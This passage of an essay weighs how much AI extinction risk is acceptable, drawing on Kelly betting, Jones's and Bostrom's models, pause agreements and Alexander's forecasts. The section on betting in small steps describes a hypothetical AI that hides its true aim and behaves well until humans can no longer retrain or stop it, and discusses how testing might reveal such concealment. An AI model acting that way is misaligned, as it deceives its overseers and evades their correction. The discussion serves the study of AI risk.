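where c is consumption, measured so that today's American average is 1, and ū is a constant that makes life better than death. He gets the constant from what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times their average consumption of $40,000. Since ln 1 = 0, this makes ū equal to 6. Extinction therefore costs each person six units of utility a year, which is a great deal but not infinite.

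Utility still falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, but only for people who are alive. With these numbers, being dead is about as bad as living on $100 a year. Logarithmic utility therefore rules out gambling with extinction only if we treat extinction as zero wealth. Otherwise, it permits very large gambles. Permanently doubling everyone's consumption would add ln 2, or about 0.69, to the present utility of 6, which would justify a one-time extinction risk of up to 0.69/6.69, or about 10%.

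In Jones's first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, and a planner chooses when to stop. With logarithmic utility, the best choice is to continue for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. At a yearly risk of 2%, the planner should never start. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

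The result changes sharply if the value of extra consumption falls faster as consumption rises. Economists measure how fast it falls with a number, γ. Under logarithmic utility, γ is 1, and doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. If γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter, and if γ is 3, to an eighth. Jones (2025) explained the idea in slides by saying that people don't need a fourth flat-screen TV. With a yearly risk of 1%, if γ is 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

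When γ is above 1, utility also has a ceiling. If γ is 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, even with infinite consumption.

Jones's second model gives the highest one-time risk of extinction worth taking to adopt AI at all. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and in some versions the death rate also halves. The table shows the highest acceptable risk and the stake that the same γ implies for one flip of Alexander's coin.

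| γ | Stake on Alexander's coin | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 50% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 27% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 18% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Of the three utility functions, the one that leads to Kelly's stakes thus permits the highest risk of extinction. With γ at 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2% is close to the limit on acceptable risk for 10% growth when γ is 3, although he was thinking of knowledge, not wealth.

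*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) found a similar divide in a model where the danger grows with consumption. If γ is above 1, very little extinction risk is acceptable, however fast AI makes the economy grow. If γ is 1 or below, much more risk is acceptable, and the amount depends more on growth.

The last column of the table shows that people who would take little risk for wealth might take a lot for longer lives, because longer lives don't run into diminishing returns the way consumption does. Giving the future more weight widens this gap. When γ is 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't reduce deaths, and raises it from 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate.

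In another of Jones's examples, AI doubles how long people live, which doubles the number alive at any time. A utilitarian who values future people as much as present ones would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for this. Cowen's game, where the risk was 49%, has the same break-even point. Diminishing returns to wealth give no reason to refuse Cowen's game, because its prize is a second Earth full of people.

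Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and that their view could lower the acceptable risks. His model also leaves out the options of waiting until AI is safer or paying to make it safer.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers the cost of safety. People's usual willingness to pay for safety implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the cases the paper considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger from AI is justified, even with no weight given to future generations. Alexander's gambler can choose his stake but can't pay to improve his odds in this way.

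## Is building AI a bet of everything?

Alexander's comparison treats AI as a single bet that one player can decline at no cost. His readers disputed every part of this.

### Betting in small steps

One reader pointed out that a Kelly bettor can stake far more in total than he started with, as long as he spreads it over many smaller bets. AI research has also been a series of separate bets, such as a chess program, a chatbot and an image generator, any of which could have failed without ruining anybody. On this view, following Kelly means doing some research, then doing more if it goes well.

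That works if people can tell when they have lost. A gambler always can, but Alexander had warned that a faulty AI might pretend to work well. Six days after the Kelly essay, he explained how in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). Suppose developers train an AI to make cake, but its goal ends up being a certain arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake meets this goal 94%, and some useless crystal meets it 99.9%. People would retrain the AI or switch it off if it made crystals, so it makes cake until they can no longer stop it. Alexander compares it to a Soviet sympathiser who acts like a perfect patriot for years to get into the CIA.

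How much small steps help depends on how often such an AI would reveal its hidden aim in tests. Suppose a new system has a 20% chance of having such an aim. If the aim would show in half of all tests, five clean tests lower the chance to below 1%. If it would show in only one test in ten, five clean tests lower the chance to 13%. If it would never show, the chance stays at 20% after any number of tests.

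In *My AI Opinions*, a list of forecasts from June 2026, Alexander gives a 50% chance that, before it is too late to stop AI, an AI disaster or near-disaster will scare people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. One of his reasons is that an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has little to gain from waiting to act. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is less hopeful. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he points to growing evidence that current systems are starting to show awareness of their own situation, which could lead an AI to hide its aims.

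Small steps reduce the danger without removing it, because tests on an AI too weak to take over can't directly show what it would do once it was strong enough.

### The cost of waiting

Another reader argued that *refusing* to build AI is the 100% bet, because it makes sense only if AI is certain to turn out badly. This is wrong, since people can sensibly decline a bet they would probably win. But unlike a casino player who declines a bet and keeps his money, people who wait for AI go on dying.

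In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to measure this loss. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

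In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, a launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

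Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. The average person has roughly a one-in-40 chance of dying during each year of waiting, so waiting is worthwhile only while the risk from AI is falling fast enough to make up for this. The table shows the waiting times he finds best and the level of risk at which his assumptions imply people should stop waiting.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
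|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

(The yearly falls are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% to 18%.)

Bostrom also considers people who value extra years less the more they already have. He measures this with a parameter like Jones's γ, where 0 means linear utility and 1 means logarithmic utility, and takes a value of 0.26 from health economics. In the simplest model, this lowers the 97% limit only to about 93%. Logarithmic utility would lower it to zero, because immediate death would count as infinitely bad, but people don't value their lives that way, since they accept a small risk of death whenever they cross a road.

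In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best policy is to move quickly until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, then pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it. Researchers would learn most during that pause, because they could study the actual system. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If medicine slowed ageing without AGI, fewer people would die while waiting, and the best pause could be much longer.

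Most of the criticism concerned whose interests Bostrom counts. He considers only people alive today and leaves the interests of future generations for later work, so in his model extinction is no worse than the deaths of eight billion people. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that this assumption alone settles the answer. He added that, under the same assumption, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that even people alive today want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or the survival of the world.

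Bostrom replied that he considers this view worth studying separately as one part of a more plausible moral view, but not correct by itself. He also said that love for one's children is a reason to wait, while love for one's parents is a reason to hurry.

Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom also notes that x can stand for the expected share of people who die. Read that way, the formula would even justify killing 96% of humanity for certain to give everyone else 1,400 years.

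When to launch depends heavily on whose interests count. Suppose people care only about whether humanity survives, and dangers other than AI have a 0.5% chance of ending it each year. If AI risk falls by a tenth each year, they should launch when it reaches about 4.5%, not 19%. Starting from a 20% risk, they should wait 14 years instead of eight months. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) reached a similar conclusion. He was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he warned that selfish actors would accept more.

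Bostrom is right that declining the bet isn't safe. But Alexander's essay is about civilisation, which can outlive its members, and for civilisation the acceptable risk is much closer to Aaronson's 2% than to 97%.

### Where the odds come from

People who opposed nuclear power also believed they were saving the world. One reader thought these opponents would have put the odds of disaster about as high as Alexander does for AI, which would leave Alexander with only a gut feeling that AI is different.

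Alexander can answer that a reactor accident ruins a region at worst. But some activists feared that nuclear power would spread nuclear weapons, and anyone who expected this to end civilisation could have made the same argument against nuclear power. A bettor can use the Kelly rule to work out how much to stake only after estimating the odds some other way.

Later in March 2023, Alexander returned to this problem in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to Tyler Cowen, the economist who had asked Bankman-Fried about doubling the Earth. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that extinction was one distant possibility among many, and that society should "take the plunge" with AI. Alexander answered that not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect it to be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching,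 he argued, nobody would know what it would do, but everyone would have good reason to worry.

Alexander considered three ways of going from ignorance about AI to a low estimate of the risk of extinction. The first is to look at past cases. None of the perhaps hundred major inventions since the start of farming has caused human extinction, which suggests a risk near zero. But by his count, a more intelligent human species has arisen and its predecessor has died out about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument. The second way is to list a hundred possible futures and give each a 1% chance, but a person could then make extinction seem as unlikely as they liked by thinking of more futures. The third is to treat anything unproved as having no chance of happening. Alexander recalled that before anyone had studied whether the new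 coronavirus could spread between people, doctors said there was no evidence that it could.

These arguments work against Cowen, but they don't support the even odds in Alexander's own essay. He says that someone totally ignorant about a statement should give it a 50% chance, and that anyone with a different number needs to make a case for it. This rule is inconsistent, because a totally ignorant person would have to give 50% each to AI killing everyone, AI making everyone immortal and AI changing very little, which adds up to 150%. Alexander himself put the risk at about 33% that month, not 50%.

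Bostrom does something similar in his model of safety testing. He treats seven levels of risk between 1% and 99% as equally likely, and their average is exactly 50%. He at least says that this is an assumption, and the planner in his model revises it as test results come in.

### What would ten things like AI be?

Alexander's reply to Cowen complicates the ten-technologies calculation. If AI is as unprecedented as an alien starship, it is hard to say what the other nine technologies would be. Without them, humanity takes the gamble only once, and the calculation no longer leads to near-certain doom.

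The other nine bets could be later generations of AI, though they wouldn't be independent or have the same odds. Alexander's most likely scenario in 2026 is that people trust the first superintelligent systems enough to let them work on making later ones safe. If so, surviving the first bet would make the next ones much less dangerous.

A better answer is to group technologies by the worst they could do. An engineered virus that could kill everyone would then belong with AI, however different the two are otherwise, and a nuclear reactor would not. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book behind If Anyone Builds It, draw the line this way. They champion nuclear power, cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), and ways of making humans more intelligent. They would let customers who understand the dangers risk their own lives on a mad invention. They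 think it is a different matter to risk the lives of customers who haven't agreed, different again to risk bystanders, and different again to risk the whole human species.

This distinction doesn't depend on the Kelly rule or on having ten similar technologies, but it leaves open how small a risk to the whole species would be acceptable. Yudkowsky and Soares hardly need to answer that, because they think the odds of surviving superintelligence are very poor. Even so, Bostrom notes that they seem to want people to build superintelligence after a very long delay. They disagree with him mainly about how dangerous it is and how long to wait.

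### Rival developers

A gambler can leave the casino and keep his money, but if one AI developer stops, its rivals can carry on and everyone's lives remain at stake. One of Alexander's readers thought this gives even worried scientists a reason to build AI before less careful people do. The reasoning can be sound for a developer who is more careful than the others, but every developer can believe that about itself.

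The leading developer could still use up its lead by pausing to make its system safer. Bostrom finds this the most attractive kind of pause because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But in early 2026 he thought any such lead was only a few months.

A longer pause needs an agreement, and agreements may get harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) models a leader and a follower while computing power keeps growing. The follower would need 12 months to catch up when the pause starts, but less than six after both sides have kept to the pause for two years. For a proposed three-year pause, the latest review date the model can support is about month 19, or month 25 if the two sides also do matching safety research.

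*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of running AI at its present level from the danger of making it more capable. A pause stops only the second danger, so a month's delay is worthwhile only if that month's safety research prevents more harm later than existing systems risk causing in the meantime. Because computing power keeps growing, a laboratory that pauses may also advance faster when it resumes than it did before, which could cancel some of the benefit.

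Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early, push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or become a permanent ban.

Rivalry weakens Alexander's argument as advice to any one company, but it matters less to his actual argument, which was about what society should do. The question is then whether enough governments can act together.

### Alexander's estimates from 2023 to 2026

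Alexander's estimate of 33% in March 2023 was near the middle of a wide range. The estimates he collected that month ran from 2% for Aaronson to what seemed to be above 90% for Yudkowsky. People working on AI alignment, the effort to give AI the aims its makers intend, averaged about 30%.

In June 2026, he gave a 20% chance that the first AIs that humans could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity. If they did not, he saw a 30% chance of some other permanent loss of human potential, for example through a cruel dictatorship or a war on the way to superintelligence. Together these make a 44% chance of permanent disaster. His earlier figure was about extinction, so the 20% is the closer match, and it shows that he had become more hopeful about survival.

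He also estimates that a really good alignment team with plenty of computing power and several years to work would lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre team in a hurry.

Others remained far more pessimistic in 2026. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper put the risk of ruin well above 50% and called any estimate under 15% clearly bad thinking. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, developers who race each other have an 80% chance of causing a global catastrophe, though this figure follows from assumed levels of danger.

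Alexander now supports a slowdown in AI development. The United States and China would monitor each other's data centres and limit training to a slow, agreed rate, so that researchers could test each generation of AI thoroughly. He thinks this could gain 20 to 50 years. He is less keen on a complete stop, because better technology would eventually let small groups elsewhere race ahead.

Alexander doubts that the US and China will agree to a well-designed pause soon. He gives a 15% chance that talks would produce one if the US government decided it wanted a pause and approached China now. China is behind and would gain from a delay, but he has heard that it rarely agrees to anything, and he expects the Trump administration to handle the talks badly. He gives a 40% chance of a good agreement at some point before humans lose the ability to stop AI, since a frightening accident or a different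 American government could make one more likely.

Alexander also sees danger in waiting. He estimates that over a 30-year pause, humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself through biological weapons, 5% through nuclear war and 5% through social decline. He admits that he invented these numbers and that their total is almost as high as his figure for AI. He still expects a pause to do more good than harm, partly because it might also prevent lesser disasters such as dictatorship, and partly because it might be much shorter than 30 years. He thinks a five-year pause would be an easy choice.

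Alexander's figures mostly support this. The three dangers together come to about 14% over 30 years. If a successful AI would have removed them, a 30-year pause improves humanity's chances of survival only if it cuts the risk from AI from 20% to below 7%, while a five-year pause must cut it only to about 18%. If we count every kind of permanent loss, the 30-year pause must cut the risk from 44% to 35%. The case for a long pause therefore depends heavily on preventing outcomes that people would survive. Alexander's comparison with losing everything at a casino leaves out those outcomes.
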